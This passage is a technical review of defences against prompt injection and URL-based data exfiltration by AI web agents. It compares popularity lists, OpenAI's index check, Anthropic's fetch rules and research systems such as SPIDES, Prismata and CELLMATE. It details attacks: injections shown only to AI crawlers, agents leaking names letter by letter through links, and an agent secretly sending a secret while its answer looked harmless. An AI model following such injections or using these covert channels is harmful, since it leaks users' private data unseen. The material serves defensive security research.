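Tranco is a list for researchers that averages other lists, partly to make manipulation harder. Its website, *Tranco*, by Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues, gives its current sources as Umbrella, Majestic, CrUX, Cloudflare Radar and a DNS ranking from Farsight. Users can choose to remove domains that Google considers dangerous, but an organisation that uses the standard list to decide where agents may browse would need to add that check itself.

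### How well the ranks match real traffic

The argument for trusting popular sites depends on their visitors, so it is only as strong as the list's estimate of visitor numbers. Ruth and colleagues tested the lists against the records of Cloudflare, which carries about 10% of web traffic. They took the sites on each list that use Cloudflare and compared them with an equal number of the busiest sites in Cloudflare's records. They did this for seven measures of traffic, such as total requests and distinct visitor addresses.

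To score the overlap they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sites on both lists by the number on either:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Two lists of 100 sites that share 90 score 90/110, or 0.82. Two lists of equal length with a score of *J* share a fraction 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of their entries. CrUX scored between 0.23 and 0.43, so it shared roughly 37% to 60% of its entries with Cloudflare's top sites. Umbrella came second with 0.17 to 0.29. Alexa scored 0.13 to 0.19 and Majestic 0.13 to 0.15, so only about a quarter of Majestic's entries matched.

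These scores look worse than they are, because popularity has no single definition. Cloudflare's seven measures scored only 0.28 to 0.82 when compared with each other. CrUX comes close to that range, but the other lists mostly do not.

Ruth and colleagues also checked how often lists put sites in too high a bracket, where each bracket is ten times as long as the one above. Of the sites they could check in Alexa's top 10,000, 70% belonged in a lower bracket according to Cloudflare, and 27% belonged at least two brackets lower. For CrUX, the figures were 47% and 1%. A site placed two brackets too high has a far smaller audience than its rank implies, so fewer people would notice if something went wrong.

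Majestic, Umbrella and Tranco had errors similar to Alexa's. At the time, Tranco averaged Alexa, Umbrella and Majestic. It has since dropped Alexa and added CrUX and Cloudflare Radar, so it is probably more accurate now, but the 2022 results predate these changes.

Whether a site counts as popular can also depend on which list is used. Le Pochat and colleagues found that only about 70,000 of the roughly 2.82 million sites listed by Alexa, Umbrella, Majestic or Quantcast in 2018 appeared on all four lists.

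### How many listed domains are dangerous

On 31 May 2018, Le Pochat and colleagues checked the four lists against Google Safe Browsing, the service behind the warnings about dangerous sites in Chrome and Firefox. Adding up their counts by category gives these totals:

| List | Flagged in the top 100,000 | Flagged in the whole list | Share of the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 132 | 547 | 0.05% |
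| Umbrella | 41 | 1,011 | 0.10% |
| Majestic | 171 | 2,162 | 0.22% |
| Quantcast | 11 | 224 | 0.04% |

These rates are low, which supports the case for trusting popular sites. Majestic's rate is the highest, perhaps because links to a site often remain after it has lost its visitors or its owner. About three quarters of Majestic's flagged domains were flagged for malware.

A higher rank didn't always mean a safer site. On Umbrella and Quantcast, the top 100,000 had a clearly lower share of flagged domains than the whole list. On Alexa the share was higher, at 0.13% of the top 100,000 compared with 0.05% of the whole list. Of the 132 flagged domains in Alexa's top 100,000, 85 were flagged for social engineering, a category that includes phishing, and four of those 85 were in the top 10,000. A successful scam attracts visitors, so Alexa may have ranked some of these sites highly because of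 traffic from their victims.

A check on a single day also misses domains that were dangerous earlier or became so later. Rweyemamu and colleagues cite a study by Lever and colleagues in which more than 100 domains were in Alexa's top 10,000 on the day they were blocklisted. But blocklists can be wrong about popular sites. Rweyemamu and colleagues also cite Pitsillidis and colleagues, who found an overlap of 1% to 2% between blocklists and Alexa's top million but treated the matches as mistakes in the blocklists.

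Neither Le Pochat and colleagues nor Rweyemamu and colleagues ran the same check on a sample of unranked domains, so their counts can't show how much safer listed sites are than the rest of the web. The counts also can't show what share of harmful sites a popularity rule would refuse, because that depends on how many harmful sites are not on the list.

### Domains that stay on the list for a year

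Some researchers have tried to make top lists safer by keeping only domains that remain ranked for a long time. They reason that malicious domains are usually blocklisted within a few days, so few should stay ranked for a year. Rweyemamu and colleagues appear to have been the first to test this. They downloaded the Alexa and Umbrella lists every day for a year from 14 October 2017, and looked up the domains in Safe Browsing in the last week of October 2018.

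Each list had a million places, but the entries changed so often that 24 million different domains appeared on Alexa during the year and 7 million on Umbrella. About 93,000 domains stayed on Alexa all year, and about 304,000 stayed on Umbrella. The last column below gives the one-day counts by Le Pochat and colleagues for comparison.

| List | Flagged among domains ever ranked that year | Flagged among domains ranked every day | Flagged on one day in May 2018 |
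|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 65,755 of 24 million (0.27%) | 27 of 93,000 (0.03%) | 547 of 1 million (0.05%) |
| Umbrella | 34,974 of 7 million (0.50%) | 292 of 304,000 (0.10%) | 1,011 of 1 million (0.10%) |

The share of flagged domains was about nine times lower among the persistent Alexa domains than among all domains ever ranked. On Umbrella it was about five times lower. Flagged domains evidently left the lists faster than others, as the argument implies they would.

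But this comparison exaggerates what a gate would gain by requiring a full year on the list. Only 6.1% of the 24 million Alexa domains were on the list for more than 50 days, so a gate that used the current list would never allow all of them at once. Compared with the list on a single day, which is a fairer baseline, requiring a full year roughly halves Alexa's rate and leaves Umbrella's about the same. This estimate is rough because five months passed between the two checks.

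The timing of the Safe Browsing check also creates errors in both groups. A scam that appeared on Alexa for two days in January may have vanished from Safe Browsing by October, so 0.27% is probably too low. Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* reported in 2024 that the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes. A reputable site that criminals altered in March and its owner repaired in April would also pass the check in October, so the 0.03% leaves out some persistent domains that were dangerous for part of the year. This second error is more serious for a gate, because the gate would allow the persistent domains.

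Some of the survivors were more than borderline cases. Of the 292 on Umbrella, 231 were flagged for unwanted software, 33 for malware and 28 for social engineering. One of the 27 on Alexa had been in the top 10,000 all year. Two malware domains on Alexa fell short of the full year, one by a day and the other by two.

The rule would also exclude more than 90% of the domains on Alexa on any given day, and almost 70% of those on Umbrella. A single day's absence disqualifies a domain, and many sites drop off every weekend because people browse differently then.

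### Who relies on the lists

Security researchers have often treated popular sites as safe. Le Pochat and colleagues found 133 papers that used Alexa's list at four leading security conferences between 2015 and 2018. Nineteen of those papers used it as a source of harmless sites, for example to train a detector.

To find out who else uses top lists, Xie and Li got new, nearly empty sites onto three of them in 2022 and recorded who visited. Universities and research institutions accounted for only 1% to 2% of the new visitors to sites in the top 10,000 of Alexa and Umbrella. Many more came from cloud services, internet providers and company networks, including those of security firms. Between 6% and 9% came from addresses that at least three security vendors considered malicious. This method can show who crawls listed sites but not who trusts them, because an organisation that merely allows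 every listed domain has no reason to visit.

Le Pochat and colleagues reported in 2018 that Quad9, a free DNS service that blocks malicious domains, exempted every domain on Majestic's popularity list from blocking. Quad9 explained on an older version of its website that it did this to avoid blocking legitimate domains by accident. The exemption gave popularity a lot of weight, because it applied even when Quad9 had evidence that a domain was malicious. Majestic also had the highest share of flagged domains of the four lists, and Quad9's users had reason to expect protection from those domains.

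Such reliance may be common. Alex Greenland, who runs the security firm Epi, told KrebsOnSecurity that browsers, DNS services and other safety tools use Cloudflare's ranking to help decide what to trust. He said many people and systems naively consider the domains in the top 10 and top 100 safe, and those would have included the Aisuru domains.

Microsoft offers businesses a ready-made allowlist for agents, made up of sites that people commonly use at work. Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot* describes this list as curated, so a botnet could not get a domain onto it just by generating traffic. Copilot can browse only domains that an administrator has authorised, and the administrator's blocklist overrides the allowlist.

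Google gives its own list of "likely-benign" sites a smaller role in the current version of Safe Browsing. According to Google's *Real Time Mode*, if an address is on the list, the software skips the live query to Google but still checks the address against threat lists stored on the device. It normally makes the live query for other addresses. Google doesn't say whether popularity determines which sites are on the list, but a gate could use a top list in the same way. A popular site that turned hostile might then escape detection until the next update of the stored threat lists, but its rank would not protect it after that.

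## The case for opening only addresses already seen on the public web

Domain age, DNS history and popularity all relate to who runs a site. In January 2026, OpenAI argued that a check meant to prevent leaks should instead test whether a crawler with no access to information about the user has already recorded the exact address.

An attacker's own domain can pass this test, but that isn't a flaw for this purpose, because an address a crawler found last month won't contain a document title the user mentioned this morning, except by coincidence.

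### How OpenAI's check works

The crawler has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data. Before ChatGPT automatically loads an article or image, OpenAI's software checks whether the exact address is in the crawler's index. If it is, ChatGPT loads it. Otherwise, the software either has ChatGPT try a different website or warns the user that the link isn't verified and may include information from the conversation. The warning shows the address, and the user can still open it.

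The match has to be exact because an attacker can attach data to any URL. Suppose the index contains example.com/collect. If an injection causes the model to append the user's email address, the crawler will never have seen the resulting URL, so the check rejects it. A check on the domain alone would have let it through.

The index also has to be independent of users. If it collected addresses from people's browsing, one leak could add an address containing a secret to it, and the check would then treat that address as public.

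Embrace The Red adds that, as far as its author knows, ChatGPT also accepts any address the user types, for the rest of that chat.

### From image links to a crawler's index

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes Embrace The Red, reported the underlying problem to OpenAI in early April 2023. ChatGPT could display images from other servers, so an injection could make it write an image link containing private data, which the user's browser would send when it loaded the image. Microsoft fixed the same problem in Bing Chat in May 2023 by generally preventing such images from loading.

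OpenAI's first fix, in December 2023, made the ChatGPT web app check each image's link with an OpenAI service called url_safe before displaying the image. OpenAI didn't publish the criteria. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger describes testing 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit. Nine passed, which was enough to leak the word "hi" one letter at a time. The iPhone app didn't have the check.

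The service also allowed some entire domains, including hosting services where any customer can read the logs. Rehberger reported several such gaps in October 2024, and some could still be exploited in 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. By then the attack could reach a summary of the user's recent conversations. Rehberger says OpenAI next tightened its controls around August 2025.

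The security company Radware reported a related leak on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI told the company on 3 September that it had fixed the problem. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that after the fix, ChatGPT opened addresses only exactly as it received them, without adding anything. On 26 September, Radware reported a way around this rule. A hostile email supplied a ready-made address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT leaked the private data by opening the addresses in the order that spelled it out, so it never had to write an address itself.

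OpenAI's fix of 16 December 2025 stopped ChatGPT from opening a link in an email unless the link was in a public index or the user had supplied it, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026), an Ars Technica article. An attacker then had to publish pages at a set of addresses and get them into the index before ChatGPT would open links to them in an email.

OpenAI described the index check in January 2026 and released a paper with it, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. According to Embrace The Red, the paper acknowledges that the one-address-per-letter method can still work if all the addresses are in the index. Rehberger points out that anyone with a larger website or blog probably has 36 indexed pages already.

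### What a match guarantees

OpenAI says the check is meant only to stop the agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the address. It doesn't cover data the agent types into a form, as in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's demonstration, or assess whether the page is deceptive.

An attacker who wants an agent to read an injection can publish a page and wait for a crawler to index it. Researchers at the security company Tenable did this in *HackedGPT* (2025). They set up websites on subjects nobody else had written about, such as a team called the LLM Ninjas, and showed the injection only to ChatGPT's browsing system. Once OpenAI's crawler had indexed the pages with the injection, the hidden text manipulated ChatGPT's answer when a user asked an innocent question about the team. Being indexed helped the attack because ChatGPT found the page through the index.

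The owner can also change the page between the crawler's visit and the agent's. A gate could require the page to match the crawler's copy, but it would then block every news site's front page.

There is little independent evidence of how well the check works in practice. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether injections could make agents send out a secret. ChatGPT didn't leak it in any of 48 valid trials, but the model leaked it in up to 100% of trials when the researchers used it through the API, outside the ChatGPT product. The researchers couldn't see inside the product, so they didn't attribute the difference to any particular defence. The sample was also small. If the true leak rate were 6%, 48 trials would still produce no leaks about one time in 20.

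The same study gives a reason to put the check outside the model, where a comparison with an index doesn't depend on how anyone words an instruction. Telling the model to keep the secret confidential "in any form" cut leaks from 31.9% to none, but the rate rose to 48.8% with an instruction that named specific behaviours and left out that phrase.

### How much the choice of address reveals

When the attacker has to publish the addresses in advance, an address can't contain the secret. But the attacker can still see which one the agent opens. If the attacker has *n* addresses and has assigned each a meaning, one request reveals up to

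log₂(*n*) bits,

where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 27 addresses, one for each letter and one for a separator, a request reveals 4.75 bits. With 1,024 addresses it reveals 10.

A message of *L* characters from an alphabet of *a* symbols contains at most *L* log₂(*a*) bits, so the number of requests it needs is

*r* = ⌈*L* log₂(*a*) / log₂(*n*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A 30-character name written with 27 symbols contains about 143 bits. The table compares it with a six-digit login code, which contains about 20.

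| Addresses available | Bits per request | Requests for a 30-character name | Requests for a six-digit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 143 | 20 |
| 27 | 4.75 | 30 | 5 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 15 | 2 |
| 19,683 | 14.3 | 10 | 2 |

With 1,024 addresses, the attacker can assign one to every pair of characters, since there are 27 × 27 = 729 pairs. That halves the number of requests but takes many more pages. Publishing them is cheap, so the main obstacles are getting the crawler to record them all and the model to follow a longer code correctly. Rehberger suggests that an attacker could use thousands of addresses.

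These rates are far below what an unrestricted address allows. An attacker who can freely fill 200 characters of an address, choosing each from 64 symbols, can send 1,200 bits per request, about 250 times as much as by choosing among 27 addresses. A 10,000-character document would take 50 requests without the check but about 5,000 with it, even if the attacker had 1,024 addresses to choose from. The check therefore protects long documents well but does little to protect short secrets.

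Some valuable secrets are shorter than a name. For example, one request can reveal whether the user's files mention a particular illness. The table also treats every character as equally likely, but real names are more predictable, so an attacker with a list of the thousand most likely employers could identify the right one with a single request.

The formula counts only the choice of address, but an agent's requests reveal more. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes six ways to work out which of four subtasks an agent is carrying out. In the simplest, a page offers four links on different topics and the agent opens the one it needs. The others use signals such as the number, order or timing of requests, or how much of a file the agent downloads.

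The four-link page can look like an ordinary menu and contain no injection, so a filter for hostile text would not detect it. The agent can still reveal its subtask by choosing the link it needs.

### Anthropic's rule and the gap that Ayush Paul found

Anthropic lets the web_fetch tool in the Claude chat app open only exact addresses that the user entered or that Claude's search tool returned (Willison, 2026, *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*). If Claude follows an injected instruction to add the user's answers to an address and visit it, the tool will not open the resulting address.

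The tool also used to accept links from pages it had already fetched. Willison (2025) noticed this in the developer documentation in September 2025, after first hoping the tool would accept only addresses from the user's prompts.

In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed how an attacker could use those links. Paul built a website for a fake coffee shop that showed hostile text only to Claude. Paul told Claude in the text that it had to authenticate itself by finding the user's profile, and that it could reach the profile only by browsing letter by letter. Each page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, and each link led to another page like it. Claude followed the links and spelled out the user's name, employer and home city.

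The blogger dyb estimates in *The Read-Only Lie* that the attack took about 30 requests and revealed about 143 bits, the same amount as the 30-character name in the table. Paul had never told Claude the name of the city, but Claude had inferred it from the name of a high school hackathon. Deleting obvious personal details from an assistant's memory therefore may not remove everything an attacker could learn.

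The tool's rule allowed every address Claude opened, because each was a link on a page it had fetched. OpenAI's check would probably have stopped this version of the attack. A ten-character name has 27¹⁰, or about 206 trillion, possible spellings, each with its own final address, and no crawler could have recorded them all. The attacker would have had to use a limited set of published pages instead.

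Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, and it did not pay Paul a bounty. It then fixed the problem by turning off link-following.

That fix doesn't appear to be the default for developers who build their own agents on Claude. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the developer documentation, still lists earlier fetch results among the permitted sources of addresses. Developers can exclude them with the url_sources setting.

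By default, the developer version also accepts addresses from the results of the developer's own tools. If one of those tools reads email, an attacker can supply addresses by sending a message. If another runs code, Claude can write code that prints a new address, and that address counts as a tool result. The documentation warns about this and explains how to exclude such a tool. The fetch tool separately refuses addresses that appear to contain a password or key, unless the credential was in the system prompt or the text of a user's message. That check doesn't stop an address from carrying other private information, such as a name or a diagnosis.

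The current rule in Claude's chat app leaves an attacker fewer addresses to use than OpenAI's rule does. To own all ten results of a search, an attacker would first have to manipulate the search ranking, and Claude's choice among them would then reveal 3.3 bits. Under OpenAI's rule, a hostile page can point ChatGPT to any number of indexed addresses. But ChatGPT can follow links to indexed pages automatically, whereas Claude's fetch tool can't move from one page of a manual to the next unless the user or a search supplies the address.

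### Caching and single visits

Rehberger proposes two ways to reduce the remaining leak. The agent could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that a second request for the same address never reaches the attacker's server. Or it could refuse to open the same address twice in a session. With one address per letter, the attacker would then receive only the first "a" and the first "n" of "anna".

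If the attacker has 27 addresses and the agent may visit each only once, the attacker can learn at most about 95 bits over the whole session, even by seeing the exact order of the requests. That isn't enough to encode an arbitrary 30-character name. If the requests arrive out of order, the attacker learns only which addresses the agent opened, which is at most 27 bits.

An attacker can largely defeat both measures by using more addresses. Radware gave each character a separate address for each position in the message to keep the characters in order, which also meant the agent never needed to open the same address twice. A 30-character name would take 27 × 30 = 810 addresses, and anyone who can get a medium-sized website indexed could get that many. Radware told OpenAI that an upgraded version of its attack succeeded every time, though that was before OpenAI required addresses to be in an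 index.

Some products already cache pages. Tenable noticed in 2025 that ChatGPT didn't browse again when asked about an address it had already opened. Anthropic's fetch tool caches results by default, but Anthropic says this is to improve performance and reduce redundant requests, and that the behaviour may change. Developers can turn the cache off in newer versions. A cache designed for speed may not keep a page long enough to prevent a leak.

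Another weakness of an ordinary cache is that the first request still goes to the site. A gate based on a crawler can avoid this, because the crawler has already visited every permitted page. If the agent reads the crawler's stored copy, the site's owner never learns which page the agent chose, however many addresses it could choose from.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, available to personal accounts since June 2026, works in a similar way by limiting browsing to cached content. The drawbacks are considerable. Search results may be stale or missing, and the mode turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode. An agent also can't book a flight from a stored copy of the airline's website. OpenAI says that some risk remains, for example through connected apps.

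### Request limits

A limit on requests caps how much data can leak, however the attacker encodes it. If the agent can make *m* requests and the attacker has *n* addresses, the agent's choices of address reveal at most about *m* log₂(*n*) bits. Five requests could reveal about 24 bits, or five letters, with 27 addresses, and 50 bits, or ten letters, with 1,024.

Rehberger suggested in 2023 that ChatGPT should display no more than a handful of images per response. Anthropic's developer tool lets developers cap the number of fetches, but has no default limit. The cap applies to one turn of the conversation, so an injection that stays in the conversation could cause more fetches after the user's next message.

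A request limit low enough to protect a name would also stop an agent from comparing 20 hotels. A separate limit for each registrable domain would interfere less, because research usually covers many sites, while Paul's attack needed about 30 requests to one site. An attacker could respond by registering more domains and dividing the addresses among them, which costs more but isn't difficult.

The *Read-Only Lie* post suggests looking for the pattern of the attack instead. In Paul's version, each address was one character longer than the last. A detector could raise an alarm when addresses grow one character at a time and requests come faster than in normal browsing. This would take little effort, and dyb found no sign that any agent platform did it. But it would miss an attacker who used the ordinary addresses of old blog posts as the code.

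Another proposal from dyb would let agents follow links only on domains the user has named in the conversation. This would keep manuals and other multi-page sites usable but require one more confirmation. It wouldn't protect a user who names the hostile site, as someone might after seeing an advertisement for a coffee shop.

Developers who know in advance which sites their agent needs can avoid much of the problem by allowlisting those domains, which Anthropic recommends considering where leaks are a concern. An attacker would then need a way to see requests to one of the permitted sites.

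None of these measures removes every signal. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs agents, would release requests in fixed time windows, pad outputs to standard sizes and limit how much an agent can send. Its stated aim is to make the remaining leaks slow and easy to monitor, on the assumption that they can't be eliminated completely.

### Requests that bypass the check

An address check protects only the requests that go through it. In 2023, OpenAI ran its check in the web app, so each of its other apps needed a separate fix. Rehberger thinks similar mistakes could still happen, because a developer who adds a new feature may not know the check exists.

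Some requests come from software that the agent's maker doesn't control. PromptArmor, an AI security company, warned in February 2026 about agents that people talk to through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram. These apps can fetch a preview of any link in a message. If a prompt injection makes the agent write a link containing private data, the app may send the data to the attacker before anyone clicks. Because the app, not the agent, opens the address, a check on the agent's browsing never runs.

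## The case for limiting the agent instead of judging the site

A hostile review on an honest shop's website can pass every check described so far. The shop's domain may be twenty years old, with a clean DNS record, a high rank and a product page that crawlers recorded long ago. All of this evidence may be accurate, but it describes the shop rather than the stranger who wrote the review.

Some researchers conclude that no fact about a site is enough to keep a web agent secure. They would assume that any page may contain hostile text and restrict what the agent can do after reading it. If that works, an attacker gains little by buying an old domain or generating fake traffic.

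Advocates of limiting the agent also doubt that models can protect themselves. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that in several browsers, the separation between sites was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) draws on a year of running a commercial agent to argue that even a 1% failure rate is unacceptable when the agent can reach a user's bank and email. On this view, a defence has to work even when an injection succeeds.

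To compare three designs that attempt this, suppose a user asks an agent to buy a £79 pair of earbuds from a shop where the user has an account. A review on the product page contains an instruction for the agent to post the user's home address in a public reply.

### Tracking what came from the review

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to restrict where the data can go. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this to browser agents. The site's operator gives each part of a page two labels. One records whether the operator vouches for the content, and the other lists who may read it. On a shop's page, for example, the product name is trusted and public, a customer's review is untrusted, and only the user and the shop may read the user's address.

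Software outside the model then enforces the labels:

1. It replaces the review and the address with placeholders. The agent still sees the price and the order button, so it can buy the earbuds without reading the review.
2. If the task depends on the reviews, the agent can have a second model, which has no tools, read them and store its answer behind another placeholder.
3. The agent can also ask to see the review itself. The software then treats everything the agent does afterwards as possibly under the attacker's influence.

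Two conditions determine what the agent may do without asking the user. The first, *P*<sub>T</sub>, holds if neither the agent's context nor the input to the action contains untrusted material. The second, *P*<sub>F</sub>, holds if the destination site *o* may read all the data involved:

*o* ∈ *R*<sub>arg</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>ctx</sub>,

where *R*<sub>arg</sub> is the set of permitted readers of the data in the action, and *R*<sub>ctx</sub> is the same for what the agent has already seen. Clicking or submitting a form on a trusted site requires *P*<sub>T</sub>. Typing without submitting, or acting on an untrusted site, requires either condition. An agent that has read the hostile review could therefore type the address into the reply box, because the shop may read it, but could not press "Post" without the user's approval.

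A rule that only checks data moving between sites would miss an attack that stays within one site. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) introduces such a rule, SOPGuard, which eliminated violations on the paper's own benchmark and added only 2% to 6% to running time. Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard against a message that told the agent to copy a private recovery email into a public profile on the same social network. The attack succeeded in all 25 runs with SOPGuard and in none with SPIDES.

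For their main test, they built 28 linked websites and ran 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, five times on each of five models. They assumed the worst about the models. When an attacker's instruction reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's choice with the attacker's. SPIDES blocked every attack. Combining the published results for different kinds of task and attack gives these overall rates:

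| Model | Attacks that succeeded with no defence | Tasks completed with no defence | Tasks completed with SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 91.1% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.0% | 88.2% | 77.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.5% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.8% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.5% | 58.2% | 67.1% |

Three models lost between 5 and 11 percentage points. Opus 5.5 improved, partly because SPIDES hid passwords and phishing messages from the main model. Its provider's safety filters had blocked some tasks involving that material. The improvement probably wouldn't carry over to ordinary shopping.

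SPIDES also needed an average of 1.84 user approvals per completed task, and the researchers assumed that users would judge every request correctly rather than click through. The estimated model cost roughly doubled, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task.

### Confining the review section

SPIDES depends on website operators to label their pages. In *Prismata*, Villa and Tan (2026) try to infer the labels from each page's structure instead.

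A web page is a tree in which large sections contain smaller ones, down to individual buttons. For each button, Prismata shows a model the user's task and only the path from the top of the tree to that button. The hostile review isn't on the path to "Change password", so it can't affect the decision to disable that button.

A second process works down the tree one level at a time. When it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it marks everything below as user content before the labelling model processes any of it, and nothing further down can be relabelled as trusted. Prismata then removes the reviews if the task doesn't need them, or leaves them readable but disables their controls. An agent looking for the best-reviewed earbuds could read the hostile review but couldn't use its reply button.

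This works only if a heading or similar cue comes before the untrusted text. In a sample of 5,664 pages, Villa and Tan found 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, of which 1,086 had a link, button or other control beneath them in the tree. All but 94 of the 1,086 came after such a cue. Language models did most of the classification, so the counts may contain errors.

In tests with three kinds of hostile pop-up, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, it lowered the share of tasks the agent completed from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine completed tasks. These results support the review example only indirectly, because the pop-ups were not text posted by other users. A second benchmark used such text, but its attacks rarely worked even without Prismata.

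Prismata isn't designed to stop a review that simply lies about the earbuds to win a sale. Villa and Tan consider fake reviews a moderation problem that predates agents.

### Limiting what the agent can do in the shop

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks the requests that the browser sends to the website rather than the page itself. A rule about clicks is of little use because the same click can place an order or delete an account, depending on the page. Blocking the agent's navigation tool doesn't work well either. An agent that couldn't open a site directly reached it by searching for it and clicking the result.

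In their design, each website publishes an "agent sitemap" that translates requests into named actions, such as viewing the cart or placing an order. Before the agent starts, a model selects the sites and the smallest set of permissions for the task, and the user confirms them. This model has seen only the user's instruction and the available permissions. For the earbuds, the agent might be allowed to view and change the cart and place one order of up to £80. Posting a reply isn't on the list, so the browser blocks it even if the attacker fully controls the agent. The limit of one order is needed because a price cap alone would allow several £79 orders.

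Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE with scripts that attempted 12 attacks on GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. The attacks included deleting projects and creating access tokens. CELLMATE blocked all 12 and made pages load 7% to 15% more slowly. Every attack required an action that the permissions excluded, so the test shows that the blocking works but not how many real attacks the permissions would stop.

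They didn't measure how many tasks an agent completes under these limits. The nearest evidence is a test in which three models chose the permissions for each task. They picked exactly the right set for 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and type of website. For shopping tasks that also needed a value such as a maximum price, the models got everything right only 81% to 97% of the time. Some of these mistakes would make a task fail, and others would give the agent more freedom than it needed.

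CELLMATE also doesn't track whether hostile text influenced a permitted action. If the user had asked the agent to buy the earbuds and then review them, the hostile review could make the agent include the address in its own review. SPIDES would require approval before an agent that has read the hostile text posts anything.

### Leaks that the user doesn't see

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared defences inside and outside the model. The test agent used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and had a secret in its context. The researchers asked it to summarise a page containing an instruction to send the secret to an attacker's server. They varied where the instruction appeared, whether the agent reached the page through redirects, and whether it had to send the secret whole or in four parts.

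The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of those runs, its answer to the user looked harmless. In 120 runs with harmless pages, it never contacted the server.

When the agent split the secret, the first request contained sensitive data in 26.3% of runs, down from 96.7% when it sent the secret whole. Splitting makes the leak harder to catch for a filter that inspects one request at a time, but it also made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the attacker in 77% of runs when splitting the secret, compared with about 99% when sending it whole. The exact size of the effect on detection is doubtful because the paper reports a lower figure for the first three requests combined (15.8%) than for the first alone, which is impossible under its own definition.

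The researchers then tried defences separately, with 30 runs of the simplest attack for each:

| Defence | Agent tried to contact the attacker | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags and warning together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |

The allowlist stopped every leak, even though the model was no less likely to follow the attacker's instructions. But the researchers deliberately chose an attack domain that was not on the list, so a working allowlist was almost certain to block it. They acknowledge that attackers can also send data out through legitimate sites, which this test didn't cover.

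The 88.1% figure isn't a good estimate for current products. The model was small, the secret was in plain view and the system prompt contained little beyond the format for using tools. The comparison between defences is more useful because all of them faced the same attack.

### An allowlist for one task

The allowlist in that experiment contained four hosts, three of which belonged to a fictional company, so it was very different from a ranking of a million popular domains. A reputation list is meant to identify sites that are safe for people in general, while a task list contains only the sites that one job needs. In Vardanyan's example, an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce should have access only to the customer database and Salesforce.

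For the earbuds, the task list would contain the shop and the servers that supply its images. If the review contained an instruction to visit a famous twenty-year-old website, a reputation list would allow the visit but the task list would block it. The task list could include a shop that opened last week, if the user named it. An attacker can't get a site onto the task list by ageing its domain or faking its traffic, but can still exploit a site that the task needs.

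The main difficulty is knowing in advance which sites the agent will need. CELLMATE refuses a request such as "purchase a coffee maker" because the request doesn't name a shop. When Meng and colleagues gave models tasks that didn't name a website, the models occasionally guessed one, such as sony.com for a question about a Sony television.

Chrome's relevance check lets the agent propose new sites as it works, which suits a user who wants to compare shops. In the full design that Parker describes, the agent can pass what it reads only to sites where it has permission to act. But the relevance check replaces a fixed list with a model's judgement, and Chrome still relies on its public-address check.

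### Someone still has to decide which sites to trust

SPIDES accepts labels only from sites on the user's trusted list, because a hostile site owner could label an injection as trusted. Zverev and colleagues suggest that public reputation databases could supply the initial list. An attacker who had built up a good reputation might then get onto the list.

One wrong entry on the list could do more harm than a mistake by an ordinary gate, because it could defeat the protection against both injections and leaks. When *P*<sub>T</sub> holds, SPIDES lets the agent send private data to any site. A hostile owner on the list could label an injection as trusted, and *P*<sub>T</sub> would still hold while the agent followed the injection and sent the user's data away.

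Leaving a site off the list isn't always safe either. SPIDES treats everything on an unlisted site as public, on the assumption that users have accounts only on listed sites. If a user had an account with an unlisted earbud shop, SPIDES would not protect the address saved there.

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues rely more openly on popularity in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026). Their system hides the untrusted parts of a page and lets a second model report only simple values from them, such as a number or a yes or no. It assumes that the site's owner is honest. They defend this by noting that half of internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations with strong reasons not to compromise their own content. They suggest using the system with an allowlist of trusted domains and falling back on less certain defences elsewhere.

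Prismata also assumes the site is honest, since a hostile owner could write misleading headings. Half the pages in Villa and Tan's sample came from Tranco's 10,000 most popular domains, so the pages of little-known shops may be less orderly than those in the sample. CELLMATE depends on each site to describe its own requests accurately, but it limits the damage from a dishonest description because a hostile site can't give the agent permission to act on other sites.

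Even an honest shop has to identify the untrusted parts of its pages. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to label them by hand. When a model did the labelling, it missed about 7% of the kinds of untrusted element on Booking.com, 11% on GitLab and none on Reddit. Missing labels are particularly dangerous in SPIDES, which treats unlabelled content on a listed site as trusted and public. If the user listed the earbud shop before it had labelled its reviews, the agent would treat the hostile review as trusted.

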